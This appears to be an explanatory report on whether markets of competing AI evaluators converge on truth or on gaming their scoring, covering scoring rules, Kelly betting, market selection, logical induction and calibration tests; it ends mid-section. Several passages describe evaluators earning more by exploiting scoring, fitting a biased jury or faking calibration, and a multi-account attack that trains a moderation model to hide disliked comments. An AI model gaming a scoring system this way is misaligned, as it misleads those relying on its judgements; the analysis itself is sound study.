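# Whether open markets of competing AI evaluators converge on truth or on exploiting the scoring

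## The proposal and the six conditions it depends on

An open market of AI evaluators is a way to get many judgements cheaply. Anyone may enter a model that judges or forecasts, and the organiser pays each entrant according to how well the model's answers match outcomes that someone checks later. The organiser does not need to trust the model or know how it works. The idea resembles election betting, forecasting tournaments and machine-learning competitions. Its advocates hope to use it to allocate grants, moderate online discussion and identify the scientific results that most need rechecking.

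Paying evaluators by results is meant to select for accuracy. Evaluators that judge well should earn more and gain influence over the combined answer, while the others lose money or leave. But payment by results selects for anything that raises an evaluator's payment, whether that is judging better or exploiting the scoring, which means earning more without judging the questions any better.

In this report, an evaluator is a model, or a person using one, that submits judgements or probabilities for scoring. The resolver determines the answer that the organiser scores those submissions against, and may be an event, a data feed, a jury or another AI system. The verdict is the resolver's answer, which may differ from the truth.

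### Distilled human judgement

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out one version of the idea in his February 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. He calls the method distilled human judgement, after distillation in machine learning, where a small, cheap model is trained to imitate a large, expensive one.

The proposal starts with a list of questions far too long for people to answer carefully, such as how much credit each of several thousand software projects deserves for Ethereum's success. A jury carefully answers a small sample of them. Anyone may submit answers to the whole list, using any method. The organiser compares every submission with the jury's answers, combines the submissions that fit best, and uses the combination to answer all the questions, including the great majority that no juror looked at. Submitters do not know which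 questions are in the jury's sample, so they have a reason to answer all of them properly. Ethereum's Deep Funding contests of 2025 and 2026, discussed in a later section, used this method.

Buterin expects many groups to pick the best available model and ask it everything, and he thinks this will often be good enough. He objects to doing so in institutions that have to last and that people with opposed interests have to accept. He thinks the rules of such an institution should name no particular people or outcomes, be open for anyone to check, be simple, and seldom change. A large language model fails on all four counts. Its training leaves it biased for or against particular people and outcomes, publishing its parameters does not explain its answers, it is enormously complex, and a newer model will replace it within months. A rule for scoring submissions against a jury can meet all four.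 Models with different biases then compete under that rule, and any of them can be replaced while the rule stays the same.

Buterin also argues that checking answers takes less work than producing them. A sudoku is hard to solve but easy to verify, and a jury can likewise check a sample of answers even though it could never have produced them all. The jury's checks are somewhat less reliable than this comparison suggests. Anyone can verify a finished sudoku with certainty, whereas a juror who compares two software projects is making another judgement, perhaps more careful than the models' but open to the same kinds of error.

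The scoring works on ratios, because people find it easier to say which of two projects mattered more, and by what factor, than to give either one a percentage. Suppose the jury says that project B deserves c times as much credit as project A, and a submission gives them w_B and w_A. The penalty for that comparison is

(ln w_B − ln w_A − ln c)²

and a submission's total penalty is the sum over all the jury's comparisons. If the jury says that B deserves 3 times as much as A, and a model gives B 0.4 and A 0.2, the model's ratio is 2 and its penalty is (ln 2 − ln 3)², or about 0.16. Only the ratio counts, so 0.04 and 0.02 would cost the same. The logarithm also makes errors symmetrical: a model that puts the ratio at 4.5, too high by a factor of one and a half, pays exactly what the model at 2 pays for being too low by that factor.

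The organiser finds the blend of submissions that fits the jury best and divides the prize in proportion to each submission's share of that blend, rather than giving it all to the submission with the lowest penalty. The two models just described, one at 2 and the other at 4.5, each have a penalty of 0.16 alone. A half-and-half blend on the logarithmic scale gives a ratio of exactly 3 and no penalty, so each model earns half the prize. The rule pays evaluators for what they add to the group. An exact copy of an existing submission adds nothing new, so the rule is a possible defence against copying.

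The proposal's ingredients predate Buterin's essay of November 2024, *From prediction markets to info finance*. Paul Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, proposed that an online forum have one trusted moderator rule on a limited number of comments and train a model to predict the moderator's rulings on the rest, using users' own judgements as further evidence. Buterin credits the economist Robin Hanson with a version that uses betting. A community with a trusted but slow and costly decision procedure opens a market on what the procedure would decide for each question. It runs the procedure only 0.01 per cent of the time, and then pays the traders according to the result. Since traders make money only by predicting the procedure's decisions, their prices should come to approximate those decisions.

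In that earlier essay, the market is the engine and some source of trust outside finance is the steering wheel. Buterin has kept this division since. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Merging DAOs and Prediction Markets to Support Creators* (2026), he proposed in February 2026 that an open layer like a prediction market should do the work, while a second layer sets preferences and judges the first. He wants voting in the second layer to be anonymous and tokens to play no role there, because a rich attacker could buy them up. Even if such a market imitates its judges very closely, it can inherit their flaws.

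### Prediction markets and proper scoring rules

A prediction market is the older way of paying for accuracy. In the simplest kind, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. When the contract trades at 70 cents, someone who thinks the event has an 80 per cent chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and someone who thinks it has a 60 per cent chance expects to gain 10 cents by selling. Their trades move the price until nobody who disagrees with it wants to stake more money. People therefore read the price as a probability, though it is closer to an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much each trader bets.

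Buterin is interested in these markets because outsiders can read the price without betting. He calls the general approach info finance. One starts with a fact one wants to know and then, as Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes him, tries to "deliberately design a market to optimally elicit that information from market participants". A skilled person will not spend days on analysis to win a few hundred dollars, so small markets attract little careful work. But Buterin expects AI traders to extract fairly good information even from a market with $10 of trading, which would make it practical to open millions of such markets.

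A scoring rule does a similar job without trading. The forecaster states a probability, the organiser waits for the result, and a formula turns the two into a payment or a penalty. Not every formula works, because a dishonest forecaster can "play" some of them. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write that Brier was the first to look for a rule that prevents this, in 1950. His rule, now called the Brier score, gives better forecasts a lower score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

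Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 0.7 chance and reports some number r. The expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r²

If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 0.9 gives 0.25, and reporting 1 gives 0.30, where lower is better. In general, for a belief p and a report r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is zero only when the report equals the belief. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

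Small changes to the scoring rule can destroy the property. If the organiser penalises the difference between report and result without squaring it, the forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Anyone who understands the formula will round every probability to 0 or 1, and the organiser will learn much less than the forecasters know.

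The other common proper rule is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better. A forecaster with the same belief of 0.7 has an expected log score of −0.61 for honestly reporting 0.7 and −0.76 for reporting 0.9. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

The choice of scoring rule can decide who wins. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules all rank a perfect forecaster first but can rank imperfect ones differently, even with unlimited data. For an event that happens 1% of the time, a forecaster who always gives it a probability of 0.0001 has a better expected Brier score than one who always gives it 0.05 (0.0100 against 0.0115), but a worse expected log score (−0.092 against −0.081). This is because the log score heavily penalises a near-certain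 forecast that turns out to be wrong. Every evaluator in a real market is imperfect, so "the most accurate evaluator" has no meaning until the organiser has chosen a rule.

Buterin's log-ratio penalty is a squared error as well, so by the same algebra an evaluator does best by submitting the average of the logarithms of the answers the jury might give. If the jury is equally likely to say 1 or 9, the best submission is a ratio of 3, the geometric mean, which does better than the ordinary average of 5. An honest evaluator under this rule is reporting a belief about the jury, and what the projects deserve affects that report only to the extent that it influences the jurors.

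### What a market can converge on

A market that pays by score could settle on the truth, on the resolver's verdict where that verdict is wrong, or on weaknesses in the scoring. In the last case, the leading evaluators would be those that have learned most about the payment system.

As an example of how the first two can differ, suppose that B deserves one and a half times as much credit as A, but the jury says 3 because B is better known. An evaluator that submits the true ratio has a penalty of 0.48. One that has learned that the jury favors famous projects submits 3 and has a penalty of zero. Nobody has cheated, because the rules reward matching the jury. Real markets have the same problem. On the prediction market Polymarket, holders of a separate crypto token vote on disputed questions, such as whether the company Strategy sold Bitcoin in May, and a small group of large holders often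 determines the result, as Fortune (2026) reports. Traders are paid according to the vote, even if it is wrong about what the company did.

Evaluators can converge on exploiting weaknesses in the scoring even when the resolver makes no mistakes. Readers of Christiano's moderation proposal described one such attack. The attacker runs several accounts and has them vote in a fixed pattern on comments that the moderator is sure to hide. The model learns that the pattern predicts hiding, which is correct so far. The attacker then applies the pattern to a comment that it merely dislikes. The attacker gains some control over what other people see, even though every ruling by the moderator was right.

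"Exploitable" has two senses that are easy to confuse. A scoring system is exploitable if someone can game it, which makes the scores less informative. The word can also describe a price that a trader can profit by correcting, and that correction makes the price more accurate. Defenders of markets usually have this second sense in mind when they say that competition removes errors.

The second sense has an exact mathematical form. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements as prices at which it must buy and sell. A share in "1 + 1 = 2" pays $1 once a proof appears. If the reasoner keeps the price at 50 cents, a trader can buy one share a day, risk a limited sum while waiting for the proof, and gain 50 cents every day from then on. They define a trader as exploiting the market if the plausible value of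 the trader's holdings has a lower limit but no upper limit. They prove that a computable sequence of prices exists which no efficient trader can exploit, where an efficient trader is one whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. They also prove that these prices converge, approach $1 for every provable statement and obey the laws of probability in the limit.

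This result is strong theoretical support for the idea that the pursuit of profit drives out error, but it has limits. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and "Logical Induction" describes its own algorithm as impractical. For a market of evaluators, the resolver's position matters more. In the theorem, a fixed procedure announces which statements count as proved, and no trader can bribe or mislead it. The theorem holds for any such procedure, so if the procedure announced falsehoods that did not contradict one another, prices would converge on them just as reliably.

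Prices can also be wrong when no one can exploit them. At one point in the 2016 US presidential campaign, the betting site PredictIt put Hillary Clinton's chance at 60 per cent while Betfair put it at 80. A trader who bought Clinton at 60 cents on PredictIt and Donald Trump at 20 cents on Betfair would have spent 80 cents and received a dollar whichever of them won, which is called arbitrage. But PredictIt took 10 per cent of profits and 5 per cent of withdrawals and capped each position at $850, and US taxes took more. The gap could persist because traders had too little to gain from closing it.

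### The six conditions

The argument that an open market of evaluators will converge on the truth depends on six conditions, which the following sections test in turn.

1. Weight follows accuracy. An evaluator's weight is its share of influence on the combined answer, often its share of the money staked. Accurate evaluators have to gain weight and inaccurate ones lose it, within a useful time, and the organiser has to be able to tell skill from a lucky run.

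2. Honest reports pay best. A proper scoring rule secures this for a forecaster who wants the best expected score and cannot affect the result. The condition has to hold for the prizes that the organiser really offers and for everything else that participants stand to gain.

3. Scores measure performance on unseen questions. The jury checks a sample, while users rely on the answers to everything else. A high score on the sample is worth having only if it comes from an ability that carries over.

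4. The verdict is the truth, or close enough for the purpose. The other five conditions could hold perfectly and the market would still converge on the resolver's mistakes. In some uses this matters little, because the verdict is all that anyone wants: a forum that has chosen to trust its moderator wants to know what the moderator would say. A community that asks which projects deserve its money wants more than an accurate forecast of its jury.

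5. Participants act separately. Each evaluator has to compete on its own account, without agreeing its answers with others, copying them, or appearing under several names.

6. Their errors differ. Combining many answers improves on a single one because mistakes in one direction offset mistakes in the other. Evaluators may act quite separately and still share their mistakes, for instance because they all use the same underlying model, and a hundred evaluators with the same error have an average with that error in it.

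## How a market shifts weight toward accurate forecasters

The first of the six conditions, that weight follows accuracy, has the most theory behind it. Economists and computer scientists have proved that, in several models of betting, money moves from less accurate forecasters to more accurate ones, and prices end up close to the best participant's forecasts. These proofs are the strongest reason to expect an open market of evaluators to converge on the truth, but they depend on assumptions about how participants bet, what they do with their winnings and who takes part.

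### Paying for the improvement

A scoring rule scores each forecaster separately, so an organiser who asks fifty evaluators the same question pays fifty times and still has to reconcile fifty answers. An ordinary betting market produces a single price, but every trade needs someone to take the other side. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) gives the example of a question on which one person knows something and everyone else knows that they know nothing. Nobody will bet against the informed person, so the price never reflects their information.

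Hanson's solution is the market scoring rule. The organiser publishes a starting probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with a new one. Once the result is in, each trader receives the score of the probability they reported minus the score of the one they replaced. Under the log score, this comes to

b × ln(new probability / old probability)

where both probabilities are those of what actually happened, and b is a sum of money that the organiser chooses.

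Suppose b is $100 and the organiser starts at 0.5. Ana moves the probability to 0.7, and Ben then moves it to 0.8. If the event happens, Ana receives $33.65 and Ben $13.35. If it doesn't, Ana pays $51.08 and Ben $40.55, so each of them has to deposit the possible loss in advance. Ana cannot change the 0.5 that she replaced. She therefore does best by maximising the expected score of her own report, which under a proper rule means reporting what she believes. If she believes 0.7, she expects to gain $8.23. An evaluator that only repeats the current probability earns nothing. (A trader who plans to come back and trade again may have other motives, which a later section covers.)

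Ben's payment starts from the probability Ana left, so the scores in between cancel. Hanson (2007) points out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that the organiser's cost therefore depends only on the first and last probabilities. If the event happens, the organiser pays $47.00, the same amount one trader would have earned for moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 in a single step. Starting from 0.5, the organiser can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or $69.31, however many evaluators take part. This makes it affordable to open markets on many small questions, provided that someone can later check the answers without much controversy, as Hanson assumes.

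### Kelly betting and Bayes' rule

What happens over many questions depends on how much each participant stakes. Someone who believes that an event has a 0.7 chance, and can buy a $1 contract on it for 60 cents, maximises expected profit by staking everything. Doing that ten times in a row gives a 97 per cent chance of ruin even if the belief is exactly right each time. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, maximises the expected growth rate of the bettor's money instead. For a belief p and a lower price m, the bettor stakes the fraction

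(p − m) / (1 − m)

of their money on the event, which is a quarter in this example. When the price is above p, the bettor stakes (m − p)/m on the event not happening.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyzes a market in which everyone bets this way. Bets on the two sides balance when the price equals the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their money. If a bettor's probability is p and the price is m, the bettor's money is multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it does not. The bettor above, who stakes a quarter of their money at 60 cents, ends with 0.7/0.6, or 7/6, of the original sum if the event happens and 0.3/0.4, or three quarters, if it does not.

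This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities from evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then divides by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. In a market of Kelly bettors, each forecaster's share of the money takes the place of the probability that this forecaster is the right one to believe. Blume and Easley (2006) reached the same result for investors in a model economy in *The Market Organism*, where they wrote, "The market is a Bayesian learner."

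In a simple example, three evaluators each start with a third of the money and assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 to the correct answer on every question. The price of the correct answer to the first question is the plain average of these probabilities, 0.633. The first evaluator's money is multiplied by 0.8/0.633, or about 1.26, while the second's shrinks slightly and the third's falls by about a fifth.

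| Questions resolved | Share of the 0.8 evaluator | Share of the 0.6 evaluator | Share of the 0.5 evaluator | Price of the next correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.633 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 31.6% | 26.3% | 0.658 |
| 5 | 75.0% | 17.8% | 7.2% | 0.743 |
| 10 | 93.9% | 5.3% | 0.9% | 0.787 |

After ten questions, the evaluators' shares of the money are in proportion to 0.8¹⁰, 0.6¹⁰ and 0.5¹⁰. None of them has changed its forecasts, so the price has improved only because money has moved to the more accurate evaluators. Real evaluators are sometimes on the wrong side of 50 per cent, which makes the process slower and noisier.

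Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal sums and bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. Each bettor had a fixed belief about the event's probability, chosen at random between 0 and 1. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. After those rounds, the bettors whose beliefs were near two thirds were the richest, and the distribution of money across beliefs matched the curve that Bayes' rule gives for the same 15 results.

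### The loss guarantee

The same arithmetic limits how far the market can fall behind its best member. Define an evaluator's log loss as the sum, over all questions, of −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. This is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Let L be the market's log loss, calculated from its prices, and Lᵢ that of evaluator i, which began with the share wᵢ of the money. Each question multiplies the evaluator's share by its own probability for what happened, divided by the market's. After any number of questions, its share is therefore

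wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ)

No one can hold more than all the money, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

When three evaluators start with equal weight, the market's total loss can exceed that of the best evaluator by at most ln 3, or about 1.10. In the worked example, the market's loss over ten questions is 3.27 and the best evaluator's is 2.23, a gap of 1.04. A plain average with fixed weights would have lost 4.57. If the pattern continued for 1,000 questions, the market's gap would still be less than 1.10, while the plain average's would be 234.

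The inequality holds for every sequence of forecasts and results, even if an adversary chooses them to do as much harm as possible. It also limits the damage that a crowd of bad evaluators can do under open entry. With a thousand evaluators that start with equal weight, the market's total loss can exceed that of its best member by at most 6.9, and with a million, by at most 13.8. But the results in the formula are whatever the resolver announces, so if the resolver is a biased jury, the guarantee applies to the evaluator that best predicts the jury's biased verdicts.

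The proof requires Kelly bettors who take the price as given, an operator who charges no fees, and winnings that stay in the market. To avoid relying on how evaluators bet, organisers can collect a probability from each one and do the weight multiplication themselves, which produces the same prices. Beygelzimer and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that prediction markets offer Kelly betting as an explicit option.

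Real markets forecast well. Hanson cites the Iowa Electronic Markets, where traders' prices beat opinion polls on US presidential elections in about three quarters of comparisons, and markets inside Hewlett-Packard that beat the official sales forecast six times out of eight. These records do not establish that the markets were accurate because they shifted weight toward better forecasters. In the online contest ProbabilitySports, which Beygelzimer and colleagues mention, the unweighted average of all the entries outperformed 99.7 per cent of participants, so most of the gain there came from averaging alone.

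### The market selection hypothesis

Economists had argued for decades that competition favours people who judge correctly. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) collects their early statements, which were mostly about firms. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may assume that firms maximise profits, because firms that don't will not survive. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the idea to traders, arguing that any group that forecast better than average would grow rich and its forecasts would have a growing influence on the price. Armen Alchian had made a more careful claim in 1950, that survival requires only doing better than one's actual rivals: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

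*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) later gave an apparent counterexample. It modelled investors, called "noise traders", who misjudge how much returns vary. They took on more risk than they realised, earned higher average returns as a result, and came to hold most of the wealth with a probability close to one. Blume and Easley object that the model fixes prices from outside, so the noise traders are not really trading with the investors whose wealth they overtake. If prices could respond, they would reflect the noise traders' mistakes more as those traders grew rich, and better-informed investors might profit from the errors.

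*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1989), by De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, presents an earlier model in which prices do respond. It argues that a different obstacle remains, because betting against mistaken traders is dangerous when their opinions may become still more extreme before they correct. That risk matters most to someone who may have to sell early, and much less to an evaluator that can hold its contracts until the question resolves.

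When prices respond and traders can bet on everything, the early writers were largely right. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that if some traders have correct beliefs and all are equally patient, only those with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to all complete markets, where people can trade in advance on every possible course of events. Suppose an event happens 70 per cent of the time and a trader is certain that the figure is 60. She thinks a long history with a frequency of 70 per cent is impossible, so she sells what she would own in such histories to buy more in the ones she expects. She eventually has nothing left, because the frequency does turn out to be 70 per cent.

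Patience is a loophole even here. In these models, a trader's fate depends on a survival index,

ln(discount factor) − distance of beliefs from the truth

The discount factor measures patience, and the distance is the average extra log loss per question from the trader's beliefs. In the long run, traders with less than the highest index lose everything. In the simplest version, a trader with a discount factor of 0.95 spends 5 per cent of their wealth each period. If an evaluator correctly forecasts 0.7 but its owner withdraws 5 per cent of its balance after each question, while a rival forecasts 0.6 and its owner withdraws 2 per cent, their indices are −0.051 and −0.042. The rival ends up with all the money, and the price settles at 0.6.

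In incomplete markets, selection can favour traders with the wrong beliefs even when all traders are equally patient. Blume and Easley describe optimists who bid up the price of an asset so far that better-informed traders sensibly spend more now and save less, which gradually removes them from the market. Evaluator markets are incomplete because they offer contracts only on a particular list of questions, so there is no general guarantee that selection will favour accurate evaluators. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that inaccurate traders lose their influence if there is a limit on the economy's resources or on how strongly traders' aversion to risk can vary with their wealth, and that the result does not extend much further.

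A market with very many traders can produce good prices without selecting good forecasters. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, analysed a market with a continuum of traders, in effect infinitely many, and found that prices become efficient even though lucky traders with wrong beliefs can outlast skilled ones. This could be acceptable to an organiser who only wants the combined answer, but not to one who wants to identify the best model and use it elsewhere.

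### Logical induction

The models so far follow a fixed group of traders. Logical induction instead requires prices that no efficient trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a short version of the reasoning. If a quick method can detect a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader using that method can profit. Unexploitable prices must therefore reflect every pattern that a quick method can detect.

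Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such prices exist by constructing them. Their algorithm works through a list that eventually includes every efficient trader, gives each a limited budget, and pools their orders, with less weight on traders further down the list. Each day it adds more traders and searches for prices at which the whole pool would gain almost nothing. It can find them because traders' orders must vary smoothly with the price. If a trader buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, for example, they do neither at some price in between.

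The proof that prices converge shows how a trader could profit if they didn't. If the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 forever, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than the cost of one share. Since no trader can exploit the market, the swings must stop. Similar arguments show that arbitrage makes prices consistent with one another. A trader who has no idea what a statement means can still profit by buying both the statement and its negation whenever they cost less than $1 together. So people or models that know one narrow thing can improve the prices of questions they could never answer.

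The prices also become accurate before the answers arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes vastly longer to run on each successive input. As n grows, the day-n price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1, although the program may not finish running on that input until long afterwards. A jury-scored market is similarly meant to use the answers checked so far to judge those that nobody has checked yet, but in the theorem somebody eventually checks every such statement.

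The resolver in this theorem never reverses a verdict, because its list of proved statements only grows. One of the accuracy results also depends on when the verdicts arrive. Prices have no lasting bias on a sequence of questions if a fast enough procedure can work out each answer before the next price is due. Without such feedback, if whole blocks of questions share one hidden answer, prices could be too high for a million questions and then too low for a billion.

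The theorem sets no deadline for convergence, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general method can calculate one. Suppose a computer could calculate, for any statement and any margin of error, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the statement were provable. Anyone could then find out whether a statement is provable by running two searches, one for a proof and one for a margin that the price still missed after the deadline for that margin. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below $1. But logicians have shown that no procedure can decide provability for every statement, so no computer can calculate such deadlines. Particular kinds of question may still converge quickly, but the general theorem gives an organiser no way to know how many questions are enough.

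### Wrong, outdated and underfunded evaluators

Logical induction eventually includes every efficient trader, while a real market has only the traders who join. If none of them is accurate, the money flows to the least inaccurate one, and the price moves toward its forecast. This can make a good price worse. Suppose the true probability is 0.7. One evaluator always says 0.6 and has two thirds of the money, and another always says 0.9 and has the rest. The price starts at exactly 0.7. The first evaluator is closer to the truth, so in the long run it ends up with all the money and the price falls to 0.6. Buterin's scoring rule avoids this particular failure because it searches for the best blend of submissions and would pay both evaluators.

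A market can also avoid it if participants treat the price as evidence. In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, traders who adjust their beliefs toward the current price produce prices more accurate than even the best of them. If both evaluators in the example put a fifth of the weight on their own probability and four fifths on the price, neither drives the other out, and the price fluctuates around 0.69. Many gamblers do the equivalent for safety by staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as making a full Kelly bet after moving one's belief part of the way to the market's.

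The market adapts slowly when the best evaluator changes, because each evaluator's money reflects its whole past record. If the first and third evaluators in the table exchange abilities after 100 questions, the third becomes the best but has almost no money left, and it needs another 100 questions to draw level with the first. Over the 200 questions, the market's log loss is about 92, compared with about 45 for always following the better evaluator. The guarantee still holds, since no single evaluator had a log loss below 91.6 overall, but it compares the market with a poor standard. Such changes are normal with AI models, because developers replace them every few months. A new model at least starts with whatever its owner stakes, so it doesn't have to recover from near zero.

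Fractional Kelly betting also helps the market adapt to change. When Beygelzimer and colleagues had 100 bettors stake a fifth of the Kelly amount, money stayed more evenly spread among them, and the price behaved as if each result counted 4 per cent less with every round. At that rate, a result loses half its influence in 17 rounds. The drawback is that the price keeps moving even when nothing has changed. In the simulation, the event had a constant probability of 0.5, but the price remained volatile long after the observed frequency had settled.

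An accurate evaluator that starts with little money needs many questions to gain a large share of the market's total. Suppose it correctly gives a probability of 0.7 while everyone else gives 0.6. If it bets the Kelly amount, its money grows by about 2.2 per cent per question on average. Starting with a millionth of the total, it needs roughly 640 questions to reach half, and starting with a thousandth, it needs about 320. If it stakes only a tenth of the Kelly amount, its money grows at first by 0.4 per cent per question. Betting recklessly is worse, as the bettor who staked everything showed, and a Kelly bettor can take money from a more accurate rival that sizes its bets badly. An evaluator's share of the money therefore reflects both its accuracy and its bet sizing, and the two are hard to separate.

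A small budget also limits a trader's influence on each question. In the market scoring rule with b at $100, a trader with $10 who is sure of the answer can move the probability from 0.5 only to 0.55. With more than two possible answers, a limited budget can also make a trader move prices in the wrong direction. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) proves that, under reasonable conditions, no market scoring rule always moves prices straight toward the beliefs of a trader whose budget runs out, and proposes a modified rule for such traders.

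One reason to give wealthier traders more influence is that their forecasts may be better. Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, argues that traders with more to invest gain more from research, so they tend to have better forecasts as well as larger bets. This would apply to the owner of a well-funded evaluator who can pay for more computing time and better data, but it wouldn't help a good model whose owner has neither. An organiser could help accurate evaluators with poor owners gain influence sooner by giving every newcomer the same starting balance, but this would also give everyone a reason to open duplicate accounts.

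## Telling skill from luck and from strategy

An organiser can give more weight to accurate evaluators only if it can identify them from their records. A good record may come from knowledge, luck or a strategy for passing the organiser's test. Game theorists have proved that no ordinary test of a single forecaster can rule out such a strategy. Comparing rival forecasters works much better, but it requires more questions than most tournaments include.

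### Calibration

People often judge probability forecasts by their calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other number they use. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast, so a score of 0 means perfect calibration.

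The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the results are among days with the same forecast. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates the two parts with a place where it rains every other day.

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
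| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

A forecaster who says 75 per cent before every wet day and 25 per cent before every dry day can tell them apart perfectly, but fails a calibration test because the forecasts are too cautious. If it rains on half the days, someone who says 50 per cent every day passes. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

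### Passing a test without knowing anything

Forecasting a 50 per cent chance of rain every day is calibrated only where it rains on half the days. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

An easier test shows how this is possible. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider a tester who compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 50 per cent on the first day. After that, they forecast certain rain whenever their past forecasts add up to less than the number of rainy days, and certain sunshine whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than a half, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage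 point of the frequency. The forecaster passes even if the weather is a series of coin tosses, in which case their certain forecasts are wrong about half the time and their Brier score is about 0.5, twice as bad as saying 50 per cent every day.

Calibration is harder to fake because it checks each forecast value separately. An adversary who controlled the weather and could predict the forecasts would make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50 per cent and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would miss by at least 50 points. A forecaster can prevent this by randomising, because an adversary who knows the method still can't predict which number it will produce.

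The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and the weather. A forecaster who knew the rule governing the weather, even a random one, could announce each day's true probability, rounded to one of a fixed list of values, and would be calibrated apart from rounding and luck. So the forecaster has a good reply to every rule. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player with a good reply to every random strategy also has a single random strategy that is good against all of them. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing anything about the weather. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), N³ days are enough to guarantee an error of at most 1/N, which means 1,000 days for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01.

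This argument hardly depends on calibration. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a theorem that Sandroni proved in 2003. If a test reaches its verdict after a fixed number of days and has at least a 95 per cent chance of passing a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are, then someone who knows nothing can also pass it with a probability of 95 per cent, on any sequence of weather. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a random choice among tests that pass the informed forecaster is itself a test that passes the informed forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that may run for any length of time, provided they use only the results and forecasts so far. Shmaya (2008) extended it further to tests that need not reject a bad forecaster within any finite time.

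Some tests avoid these theorems, but each has a drawback. The tester can demand a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history, and examine what the forecaster would have said in histories that never occurred. An organiser could ask an AI model such questions if it received the model itself rather than a stream of its answers. But the known tests of this kind may take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster. Colin Stewart showed that a tester with prior beliefs about how the world behaves can usually separate experts from ignorant forecasters, if the test may fail a few true experts whose theories the tester thought very unlikely. Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, so its security depends on how hard factoring is.

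Calibration doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything, but calibrated forecasts from an ignorant source still have some value. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that people who act on calibrated forecasts could not, in the long run, have done noticeably better by switching to some other action on all the days with a given forecast.

A proper score alone cannot show skill either. A Brier score of 0.25 may come from someone who knows nothing about predictable events or from someone who knows everything about a coin toss. To tell these apart, the tester would have to know beforehand how predictable the events were. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one.

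### What a rival adds

Suppose a hidden coin toss each morning decides whether the chance of rain is 90 or 10 per cent. To anyone who cannot see the coin, this is the same as a 50 per cent chance every day. No record of the weather alone could discredit a forecast of 50, and an ignorant forecaster can exploit this. But if a rival sees the coin and forecasts 90 or 10 accordingly, comparing the rival's forecasts with the weather can provide the missing evidence against the forecast of 50.

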